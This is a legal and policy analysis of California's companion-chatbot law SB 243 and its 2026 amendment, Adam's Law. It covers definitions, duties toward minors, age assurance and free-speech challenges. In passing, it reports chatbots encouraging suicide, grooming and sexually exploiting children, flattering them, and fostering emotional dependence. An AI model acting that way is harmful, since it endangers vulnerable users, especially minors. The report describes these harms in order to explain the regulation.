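# Legal and policy critiques of California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, and its first year in force

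## What does SB 243 require, and which parts are still law?

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. State Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, wrote it, and the Legislature passed it in September 2025 by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. Two deaths shaped the debate. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it and testified for the bill at several hearings. The other death was that of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Padilla wrote to every member of the Legislature after Raine's death, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom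 signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Hours later, Newsday (2025) reported, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from anyone under 18 unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said such broad restrictions might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors".

### The duties, section by section

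The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) added sections 22601 to 22606 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Section 22601 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that serve only customer service or similar business purposes, video game characters that cannot discuss sensitive subjects or anything beyond the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, with no size threshold. The next section of this report discusses how far the law covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

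The remaining sections set out the duties and the remedy. The last column of the table shows what happens to each when Adam's Law, the 2026 act that amends SB 243, takes effect.

| Section | Duty or right | Whom it protects | Trigger | Start | From 1 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22602(a) | AI notice: a clear and conspicuous statement that the chatbot is artificial and not human | All users | The chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human | 1 January 2026 | Stays |
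| 22602(b)(1) | Crisis protocol, including referral to a crisis service | All users | Operating a companion chatbot at all; for the referral, a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 1 January 2026 | Stays |
| 22602(b)(2) | Details of the crisis protocol on the operator's website | All users | None | 1 January 2026 | Stays |
| 22602(c)(1) | Statement that the user is interacting with AI | Known minors | The operator knows the user is a minor | 1 January 2026 | Repealed |
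| 22602(c)(2) | Reminder, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | The same, plus a continuing interaction | 1 January 2026 | Repealed |
| 22602(c)(3) | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors | The operator knows the user is a minor | 1 January 2026 | Repealed |
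| 22603 | Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | All users, indirectly | None | 1 July 2027 | Stays |
| 22604 | Warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors | All users | None | 1 January 2026 | Stays |
| 22605 | Right to sue | Anyone who suffers injury in fact | A violation that causes the injury | 1 January 2026 | Stays |

SB 243 requires operators to tell adults that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. So the operator of a product that plainly presents itself as software may owe adults no notice. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, even if that is already obvious.

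SB 243 bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must at least refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, but the act leaves the rest of its content to the operator. Garcia said on the day of the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer "be able to speak to a child or vulnerable individual about suicide". That claim goes further than the text, because an operator that maintains a protocol and sends the referral has arguably complied even if a harmful reply gets through.

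In his veto message on AB 1064, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Newsom said SB 243 required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material. The enacted duty is narrower. It requires only reasonable measures, it protects only users the operator knows are minors, and its first half covers only "visual material". A written sexual role-play with a 14-year-old would breach the second half only if the chatbot directly stated that the child should engage in sexual conduct.

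The annual reporting requirement does not take effect until 1 July 2027. Each operator must then give the Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year, along with its protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. Operators should therefore have been counting referrals since January 2026. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will post the data online. A count of referrals cannot show "the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation", which Padilla's office said the reports would cover. The count also rises with the sensitivity of the detection system and with the number of users, which operators need not report. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the law names no method and does not require them to include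 the measurements in the report.

The warning about minors is the act's broadest and simplest duty. Every user, including adults, must receive it in whatever app or browser they use. The chapter names no public agency to enforce its requirements, but a person who suffers injury in fact from a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and attorney's fees. Section 22606 leaves all other legal duties in place, and a severability clause keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

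### From the veto to Adam's Law

Tech Policy Press, in *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, called SB 243 and AB 1064 "dueling proposals", with children's safety advocates championing AB 1064. SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots but requires notices and precautions, whereas AB 1064 would have made minors' access depend on what the chatbot was capable of doing. A coalition led by a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that no general-purpose model could pass that test, because a harmless answer about weight loss might encourage someone with an eating disorder. It said companies would have had to shut out everyone under 18. AB 1064 also covered chatbots that put validating the user ahead of factual accuracy, and critics told Axios, in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), that this would make companies and regulators arbiters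 of fact. The Assembly's analysis described the bill as covering only a closed list of "the most egregiously harmful behaviors". Newsom agreed with opponents that the bill risked a ban on minors' use, but promised to work with legislators on a 2026 bill that would build on SB 243's framework.

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI early in 2026 to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to bypassing the Legislature, and the two sponsors dropped it. Its framework then became the starting point for two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

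Padilla was also carrying a smaller bill, SB 300, which would have kept SB 243's duties toward known minors and tightened them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) would have required operators to "prevent" sexually explicit output to known minors, not just take reasonable measures against it, and would have removed the word "visual" so that the duty covered written material too. The bill also replaced "knows" with "actual knowledge", although its official digest described the new standard as constructive knowledge, meaning what an operator should have known. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics endorsed the bill partly because of the constructive-knowledge standard, which the operative text did not contain.

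TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 300 together with the state Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They called the bill premature because SB 243 had not yet been tested in practice, and warned that an unqualified duty to prevent explicit content, combined with the private right to sue, came close to strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 300* (2026), largely agreed that operators would be liable for explicit content whatever measures they took. But the committee's analyst drew the opposite conclusion from the bill's opponents, writing that if the liability risk was significant, so were the questions about the products' safety for minors.

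SB 300 never reached a final vote. The Senate passed it 38–0 in January 2026 and two Assembly committees approved it, but on 30 August Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). It lapsed when the two-year session ended. Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on the same day as SB 300, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). That left SB 1119, which Padilla now carried jointly with Assembly Members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064. On 31 August the Assembly passed it 69–4 and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 39–0, according to CalMatters' vote record (2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its short title, Adam's Law, honours Adam Raine.

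### What Adam's Law removes and adds

SB 243 remains in force as enacted until the end of 2026. The first section of Adam's Law, whose full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), then restates section 22602 without subdivision (c), which removes all three duties toward users the operator knows are minors. Subdivisions (a) and (b) keep the AI notice and the crisis protocol word for word. The act does not change the report, the suitability warning or the right to sue.

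The second section of the act replaces them with a new chapter on children's safety. Operators will have to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child, under rules that the next section explains. Those that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also keep a crisis protocol for children. When a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, the protocol must either alert a linked parent or give the child direct access to a helpline. Default settings will limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. Operators must take reasonable measures against a long list of outputs, including those that simulate romantic interest in a child or discourage a child from taking breaks. The chapter also restricts advertising and the sale of children's data. Larger operators must undergo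 independent audits, with the first due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Public prosecutors can sue, and so can children who suffer actual harm from certain violations.

### The first half of 2027

On the face of the text, neither SB 243's duties toward known minors nor the new safeguards for children in Adam's Law will bind operators from January to the end of June 2027. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, unless they carry an urgency clause or set their own date. Adam's Law has no urgency clause, and its section repealing the known-minor duties sets no date, so the repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027. The sections containing the new safeguards become operative on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, give the same two dates.

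No other part of the statutes clearly keeps subdivision (c) in force. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, as codified when SB 243 took effect, contains only one version of (c) and no provision to preserve it after an amendment. SB 300 amended the same section and kept (c), so its wording would probably have prevailed if Newsom had signed it after SB 1119. The drafting of Adam's Law does not suggest an implied delay either. The law gives each postponed section an explicit July date, and it includes two versions of the audit section because the wording depended on the outcome of another bill. The repeal has neither a delayed date nor an alternate version.

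The new child protections do not become operative until July, but the age requirement has no delayed date. From 1 January, operators must either determine users' ages or apply those protections to all users. The second option probably does not bring the protections forward by six months, because the sections that create them are not yet operative. Even if it did, an operator could choose to determine ages instead and have no further duties to children until July.

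The gap looks like an unintended result of late amendments. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee considered on 1 July 2026 would have added new duties while leaving SB 243's in place, and TechNet complained about the overlap. The deletion came in the August amendments, which the Senate's floor analysis described as striking "overlapping provisions from existing law". But the new duties will not yet apply between January and July, so the deleted provisions would not have overlapped with them during those months.

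Operators will no longer have to remind a user they know is 15 every three hours to take a break, or tell that user the chatbot is an AI when it would not mislead a reasonable person. SB 243 will also stop requiring measures against sexual content for that user, though other laws on such material will continue to apply. The crisis protocol still covers all users, including minors. Companies that have already built the reminders may well keep them running while they prepare for July, and the Legislature could close the gap early in 2027 with an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

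## Which chatbots and which minors does the law reach?

Industry groups have mostly attacked SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as too broad. Child-safety groups have attacked the law as too weak because its duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor. Adam's Law keeps the definition but drops the knowledge requirement.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

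Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the test is whether a system is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of the developer's purpose or marketing. The law firm ZwillGen, in *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which considers a system's intended purpose. The firm concluded that a language model probably qualifies if a user can prompt it to act like a person over several turns. On that view, a coding assistant that would console a user after a breakup has the capability, even if few users ever ask it to.

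Lawmakers elsewhere have tried a test of intent, which covers chatbots that a developer designed or marketed to simulate personal or emotional relationships. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) traces this test to the GUARD Act, a federal bill, and lists state bills that follow it in Oklahoma, Missouri, Hawaii, Virginia and Florida. A company can fairly easily apply the test to its own product, but it can also avoid coverage by calling the product a productivity tool.

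California's definition goes on to list human-like traits and the ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, introducing both with the words "including by". Lawyers disagree about whether these are requirements or examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) lists both as parts of the definition, and Eichen and Leong assume that a covered system must be able to recall past interactions. Bass, Berry & Sims, in *California companion chatbot bill*, joins the features with "or".

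California courts usually read "including" as introducing examples, and the exception for voice assistants supports that reading. The exception applies only to devices that do not sustain a relationship across interactions, so it would be almost redundant if the definition already required the ability to sustain one. But the drafters wrote "including, but not limited to" in the crisis protocol section and only "including" in the definition, which suggests that the definition's list is not just examples. The examples reading seems slightly better, but a court could adopt either. The answer matters most for a chatbot that keeps no memory between sessions, because it might still meet someone's social needs in one long conversation.

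The customer-service exception depends instead on use. It excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies Deploying AI Assistants* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) points out that a bot used mainly for customer service may still be able to meet social needs. It suggests limiting such a bot's functions or documenting its primary purpose. Limiting the functions is safer, because showing that a bot is used primarily for customer service doesn't show that it is used only for that.

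### Four products

A romance app such as Replika, where users can pay to make the chatbot their partner or spouse, is a companion chatbot under any reading of the law. It offers a relationship, remembers its users and fits none of the exceptions.

A general assistant with memory very probably qualifies too. It can speak warmly in the first person and bring up a user's divorce a week after the user mentioned it. The exception for productivity tools does not apply, because people also use general assistants for many other things. If the operator removed the memory, coverage would depend on what "including by" means in the law's definition.

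A hotel's concierge bot is harder to place. If it only answers questions about checkout times and books tables, the customer-service exception protects it. But if the hotel builds it on a general model, has it greet returning guests by name and lets it chat about anything, the bot can provide companionship, and a lonely guest may well use it for that. *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that bots built to foster brand loyalty may stray into "companion" territory under Washington State's similar definition. A hotel can reduce the risk by confining the bot to hotel business.

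A video game character with a fixed script probably falls outside the definition, since its replies do not adapt. A character that runs on a language model is exempt only if it sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. For example, an innkeeper that can talk only about quests and swords is exempt, but not one that a player can draw into a conversation about depression.

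The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for SB 243 partly over the exemptions for games and smart speakers, according to the Assembly floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (California Legislature, 2025). The exemptions are narrower than the group suggested in its letter, because the law still covers a game character that can discuss self-harm and a speaker that forms a relationship with its owner.

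### Is the definition too broad or too vague?

TechNet, writing for a coalition that included the state Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), objected that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose models, which were less likely to leave users confused about whether they were talking to a bot. It also asked whether a model that ran a mock job interview would be meeting a "social need", and whether drawing on earlier queries amounted to sustaining a relationship. Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the draft of 3 July 2025.

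The "recent amendments" mentioned in the letter's opening words, "Despite recent amendments", cannot be those of 4 September, because the July analysis contains the same sentence. The letter is easy to misdate because the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) quoted it in mid-September. The September amendments partly met TechNet's complaint by requiring the AI notice for adults only where a reasonable person would be misled. They did not change the core of the definition, so the objection to its breadth still applies to the enacted law.

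CCIA (2025) also objected to the July draft, saying in a statement on 8 July that tools for tutoring, mock interviews and customer service could count as companions. That draft already excluded bots used only for customer service, and the Legislature later added the exceptions for business operations, productivity and technical assistance. The law has no specific exception for tutoring. In September a CCIA official again complained of "overly broad" language, this time in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

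Crowell & Moring's criticism, published on 17 September 2025 after the bill had passed, applies to the law as enacted. The firm's examples include shopping assistants that remember preferences, banking bots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" bots that encourage students. In October, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, wrote that the enacted law's coverage may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether repeated customer interactions count as "sustained", and that general-purpose products face the most uncertainty.

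Legislative staff answered the July objections by saying that the bill was about emotional attachment more than deception, so it did not matter whether users knew they were talking to software. They cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. They also drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who described social needs as those that friendship, family and romance fulfil. They wrote that a mock interview would not normally meet such a need because it does not stand in for a core relationship.

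The reply is convincing on general assistants. A definition limited to products sold as companions would have left out ChatGPT, which Adam Raine was using and which is at the centre of his parents' lawsuit. The reply is less convincing on vagueness, because staff described chatbots "designed or used" to fill emotional needs, while the definition also covers systems that are merely capable of it. A court may consult the staff's explanation, but it is not part of the statute, so the owner of a shopping bot cannot safely rely on it.

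*Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Adam's Law as it stood in June, says more firmly than staff had before that general-purpose models "can also be companion chatbots". It cites their emotional language, their memory of earlier chats and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". TechNet objected again, warning that rules for companions would also apply to productivity assistants that a 17-year-old uses for school work.

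The Legislature kept the definition anyway. The text in GovBuddy adopts it by cross-reference but excludes colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings and employers that offer one only to their own personnel. These exclusions apply only to the new children's chapter, so a college whose chatbot meets the definition may still need a crisis protocol under SB 243.

Companies have had more opportunity to shape the wording of bills in other states. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined bills introduced in 2026 in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could have covered products from Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The company did not answer questions about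 its part in the drafting. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were trying to write rules that would exempt some of their key products.

Some states have adopted broader core definitions than California's. Eichen reports in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly accessible service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. A company that wants a product left out in those states therefore has to rely on the exceptions.

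### When does an operator know that a user is a minor?

SB 243 does not define "knows". The word could have any of three meanings, which lead to different results for a user who mentions ninth-grade homework.

| Standard | What it requires | The user with ninth-grade homework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | The operator in fact knows that the user is a minor | A known minor only if the operator noticed the clue and drew the conclusion |
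| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable operator would have known | Probably a known minor, especially if there are other clues |
| Deliberate ignorance | The operator suspected it and avoided finding out | A known minor if, for instance, the operator switched off an age-prediction tool to avoid the answer |

California's consumer privacy law already uses the deliberate-ignorance standard. A business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age counts as having actual knowledge of it, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1043 (Wicks)* notes. SB 243 has no such sentence, which makes it easier for an operator to argue that only actual knowledge counts. It is also unclear whether an operator has actual knowledge of a user's age when the evidence is in a chat log that software has processed but no employee has read. ZwillGen advised operators to decide in advance what to do when a chat history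 clearly indicates a user's age.

Under a strict reading of "knows," operators have an incentive not to ask users their age. An operator that asks for birth dates must provide break reminders and meet duties about sexual content, and it risks a lawsuit each time it fails, but it can avoid all of this by never asking and treating the same teenagers as adults. The Tech Oversight Project criticized the September 2025 amendments on this ground, writing that operators "can easily ignore" an actual-knowledge standard.

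TechNet, an industry group, warned in a July letter that requiring disclosures to minors would force companies to know users' ages with certainty, and called age verification intrusive and costly. Staff replied that the July draft contained no such disclosures, only a warning to everyone. The September amendments then added duties toward minors, but only for users the operator knows to be minors. Operators therefore didn't need to verify ages, but the new duties didn't cover children whose ages nobody had checked.

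The lapsed SB 300 would have replaced "knows" with "actual knowledge". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) presented this change as one of the ways the bill would strengthen the law. On its own, "actual knowledge" is no stricter than "knows" and may even exclude constructive knowledge. The change makes more sense alongside the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, which uses the same phrase for the age signal.

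### How the age signal works

From 2027, AB 1043 requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the age signal, which shows whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. The law deems any developer that receives the signal to have actual knowledge of the user's age range everywhere the person uses the app, even if the developer wilfully ignores the signal. If the developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different, it must rely on that information instead.

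Deemed knowledge stops an operator from saying that it never checked a user's age. But AB 1043 does not say what the developer must then do, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, so the duties have to come from other laws. SB 243's duties toward known minors can no longer fill that gap, because Adam's Law repeals them on 1 January 2027, just as the age signal comes in. ZwillGen had expected the signal to trigger them. For their whole year in force, they have instead depended on the undefined word "knows".

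The age signal depends on the age someone enters when setting up the account, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet may appear to be an adult. ZwillGen also noted that AB 1043 ties the developer's duty to software users download, which leaves out someone who opens a chatbot in a browser and never signs in.

### Determine age or protect everyone

Because Adam's Law makes operators choose between these two courses, they can no longer treat a user of unknown age as an adult. An operator that chooses to determine ages starts with the age signal. If the signal is inconclusive, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law, SB 976. According to Eichen and Leong, the Attorney General's proposed rules under that law would allow age estimates from facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods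 that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. The rules would not allow operators to rely on a user's own statement of age. The two lawyers note that many other states still protect minors only once the operator knows or has reason to know their age.

The second option avoids age checks at first, but it would be awkward for a service with many adult users. Once the children's protections become operative in July 2027, adults would by default face a one-hour session limit and a two-hour daily limit, and long-term memory and push notifications would be off. The operator could lift these defaults only with actual knowledge that the user is not a child, so an adult who wants a longer conversation would still have to pass some kind of age check. An operator can also exclude minors altogether, but it must determine users' ages to do so.

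### Privacy and child safety

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued against age checks in *Concerns with Legislature's Approach to Young People's Online Safety*, a letter to legislative leaders dated 14 May 2025. It objected to age verification in SB 976 and similar bills, and separately criticised AB 1043 for restricting access by age. It mentioned the SB 243 draft only as one of the bills it said had constitutional problems. SB 243 as enacted does not require age checks, so EFF's privacy objection applies mainly to Adam's Law, which borrows SB 976's standard.

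EFF argued that age checks burden every user, because adults must prove their age too. People who hand over a document or a face scan cannot be sure that the company will delete it, and EFF pointed to a verification service that had exposed drivers' licences. Some Californians have no identification. Facial analysis has known racial and gender biases and works poorly for transgender and nonbinary people. Teenagers can also get around the checks by borrowing a parent's card. EFF also argued that people in dangerous situations speak more freely when they are anonymous. The same concern applies to chatbots, since users may tell them things they have told nobody else.

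Supporters of age checks answer that a company cannot protect children it has not identified. According to the 2026 committee analysis, the age signal keeps developers from turning "a blind eye" to children on apps meant for older users. The signal can also help protect children's privacy. The floor analysis of *AB 1043*, the age-signal bill, explains that California's limits on selling children's data apply only when a business has actual knowledge of the child's age, which the signal could supply.

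How much privacy users lose depends on how their age is checked. The age signal gives the operator only an age bracket, and AB 1043 limits what device makers and app stores may send with it. For someone who gives a true age at setup, that is a small intrusion. EFF's objections are much stronger against the fallback for browsers, where an operator may ask for a face scan or an identity document before allowing a conversation.

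Better age checks would also not prevent some of the reported harm. Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 about grooming, encouragement of suicide and sexual exploitation in chats with "child-registered accounts". The companies already had reason to know those users were children.

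## Can the law survive a free speech challenge, and can private suits enforce it?

SB 243 requires operators to make certain statements and limits what their chatbots may produce, and the First Amendment restricts both kinds of rule. Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech matters for only part of the law. The AI notice, the suitability warning and the annual report are the operator's own statements, which have some protection even if a court decides the chatbot's words have none. The crisis protocol and the sexual-content rule limit the chatbot's output, so their survival could depend on whether that output is protected.

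### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, thinks chatbot output is protected speech. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* bases this on the rights of the developer, who makes expressive choices in designing the chatbot, and of the user, who chooses words to seek information or express a thought, rather than on any rights of the machine.

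The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) explains those choices in more detail. Developers select the training text, write rules about what the model should not say, and pay people to grade its answers against the company's standards. A company could, for example, have graders reward answers critical of abortion. Users shape the output too, as when a distraught Star Trek fan asks for comfort from Commander Spock. Users also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) and other cases. The two groups filed the brief in support of neither party.

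Committee staff disagreed in the California Legislature's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, writing that a model generates text one fragment at a time and does not convey a message that a person chose in advance. They relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett thought an algorithm that carries out a person's expressive choice shares that person's First Amendment protection, but doubted that anyone makes such a choice when a language model selects what to remove. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig likewise argues that at some point machine speech can no longer be attributed to the coders. Staff adopted the conclusion of Lessig's colleague Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped".

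This answers the developers' claim better than the users'. Staff also quoted Sunstein's warning that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. They cited an article by Eugene Volokh and co-authors for the point that AI has no self to express, but that article also argues for protecting AI output, mainly because of users' rights. Staff considered users' rights only briefly, doubting that children's right to information extends to synthetic text designed to keep them engaged. That argument is limited to children, while SB 243's crisis protocol also covers adults.

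A court would probably find that free speech law gives chatbot users some protection. If a state barred chatbots from criticising the governor, users would lose access to that criticism whether or not a human had written it.

### What the Garcia order decided

Both sides cite an order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit in Florida over her son's death. Character Technologies had asked the federal court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media but had not explained why the similarity made the chatbots' output speech.

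Conway did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection, and the company could have raised the defence again later in the case. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let several claims proceed, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The July 2026 analysis says the judge "rejected" the First Amendment defence, which is true of the motion but easy to read as a final ruling. It also says the case has since settled, so the order remains one trial judge's preliminary view. It does not bind California courts.

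Free speech advocates objected even to that limited ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory, and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, says the ruling "misses the mark".

A social media ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gives the state some support. The court held that the trade group NetChoice had failed to show that algorithmic feeds are expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. The comparison to chatbots is limited, though, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot produces sentences in reply to a question.

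### Testing the duties one by one

The California Legislature's April 2025 analysis sets out the tests a court would apply. A rule that singles out speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling purpose and use the least restrictive means. When the state requires businesses to disclose information, a court may apply the easier test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under that test, the state may require factual, uncontroversial statements that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not burden the speaker too heavily.

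California lost an important case on the limits of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when the Supreme Court ruled against a state law that made pregnancy centres post notices. The Court held that *Zauderer*'s easier test did not cover a notice about services the state provided elsewhere, including abortion. It also said the state could not justify a second notice by pointing to a purely hypothetical harm.

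The AI notice looks like the SB 243 duty most likely to survive a free speech challenge, because it states a plain fact about the operator's own product. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis predicted that the notice would probably survive, even though the draft then before the committee required it at the start of every interaction and every three hours. The enacted "reasonable person" condition brings the notice for adults close to an ordinary rule against deception. The reminder for known minors is a little more vulnerable, because telling someone to take a break is more advice than fact.

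The suitability warning, section 22604 of the enacted law, is harder to defend. In a 2025 letter that cites the warning by its draft number, 22605, EFF called the duty overbroad and objected that it assumes all companion chatbots pose risks to minors, when the risk depends on how developers build and train them. The Ninth Circuit has also refused to apply *Zauderer* to a warning whose scientific basis was in dispute, in a 2023 case about a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. California's best answer is that the wording is mild, since it is hard to dispute that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

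A pending case may show how courts treat warnings of this kind. According to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*, NetChoice has sued over a law that will require mental health warnings on social media, arguing that it forces companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. The law is AB 56 (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). A ruling against it would encourage a challenge to SB 243's warning, though the state could point out that the chatbot warning makes a much weaker claim about harm.

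The rule about sexual material is the easier of the content limits to defend. Since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court has let states restrict minors' access to sexual material that adults may lawfully see. SB 243's rule also applies only to users the operator knows are minors, and it requires only reasonable measures. Restricting some explicit images, such as medical ones, might still go beyond what *Ginsberg* allows. Adam's Law repeals the rule on 1 January 2027, so a court may never decide the question.

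The self-harm rule is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it concerns a particular subject and applies to adults. EFF argued that strict scrutiny would apply. It accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but said the bill did not make clear what counted as a sufficient protocol. EFF was criticizing a draft that required a protocol for "addressing" users' expressions of suicidal thoughts. The enacted text goes further and requires a protocol for "preventing the production of" suicide content. Read literally, it could cover an adult's conversation about *Hamlet* or a brother's suicide. The required referral to a crisis line raises a separate problem under *NIFLA*, since someone other than the chatbot's operator usually runs the crisis line.

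California could ask a court to read the rule narrowly, as requiring only a reasonable procedure for people at risk. Read that way, the rule would have a fair chance of surviving, since providing a hotline number is a small burden and the state's interest is very strong. But that reading would also confirm that the duty is modest. The more the state argues that the law bars harmful replies, the more it has to defend a ban on discussing a subject.

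The annual report lies somewhere in between. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, misinformation and similar categories. The July 2025 analysis warned that SB 243's report might have the same flaw. The draft required operators to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The enacted version instead requires the number of crisis referrals, which is a fact about the operator's own conduct. But operators must also describe their protocols for prohibiting certain responses, which still resembles the reporting in *X Corp.*, though suicide prevention is far less politically divisive than hate speech.

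Some free speech criticism of SB 243 no longer applies because it concerns a rule the Legislature removed before passing the bill. The rule banned rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. It was EFF's first objection in 2025, and FIRE's complaint about SB 243 also concerns "rewarding" features. According to the final Senate floor analysis, the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements.

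At the July 2025 hearing, Padilla said, "We've tried to tailor that language very narrowly", and offered to keep working on the First Amendment issues, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

Adam's Law gives challengers more to attack. Staff defended the July 2026 version as aimed at "abhorrent content" that would probably make a human adult liable for saying it to a child. That description fits encouraging self-harm, but not everything on the list in the enacted law, according to GovBuddy's text. Operators must also take reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery and against encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, neither of which is an offence when an adult relative does it. If chatbot output is speech, those rules are content-based, and the state will need good evidence that they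 prevent serious harm.

### Lawsuits and federal override

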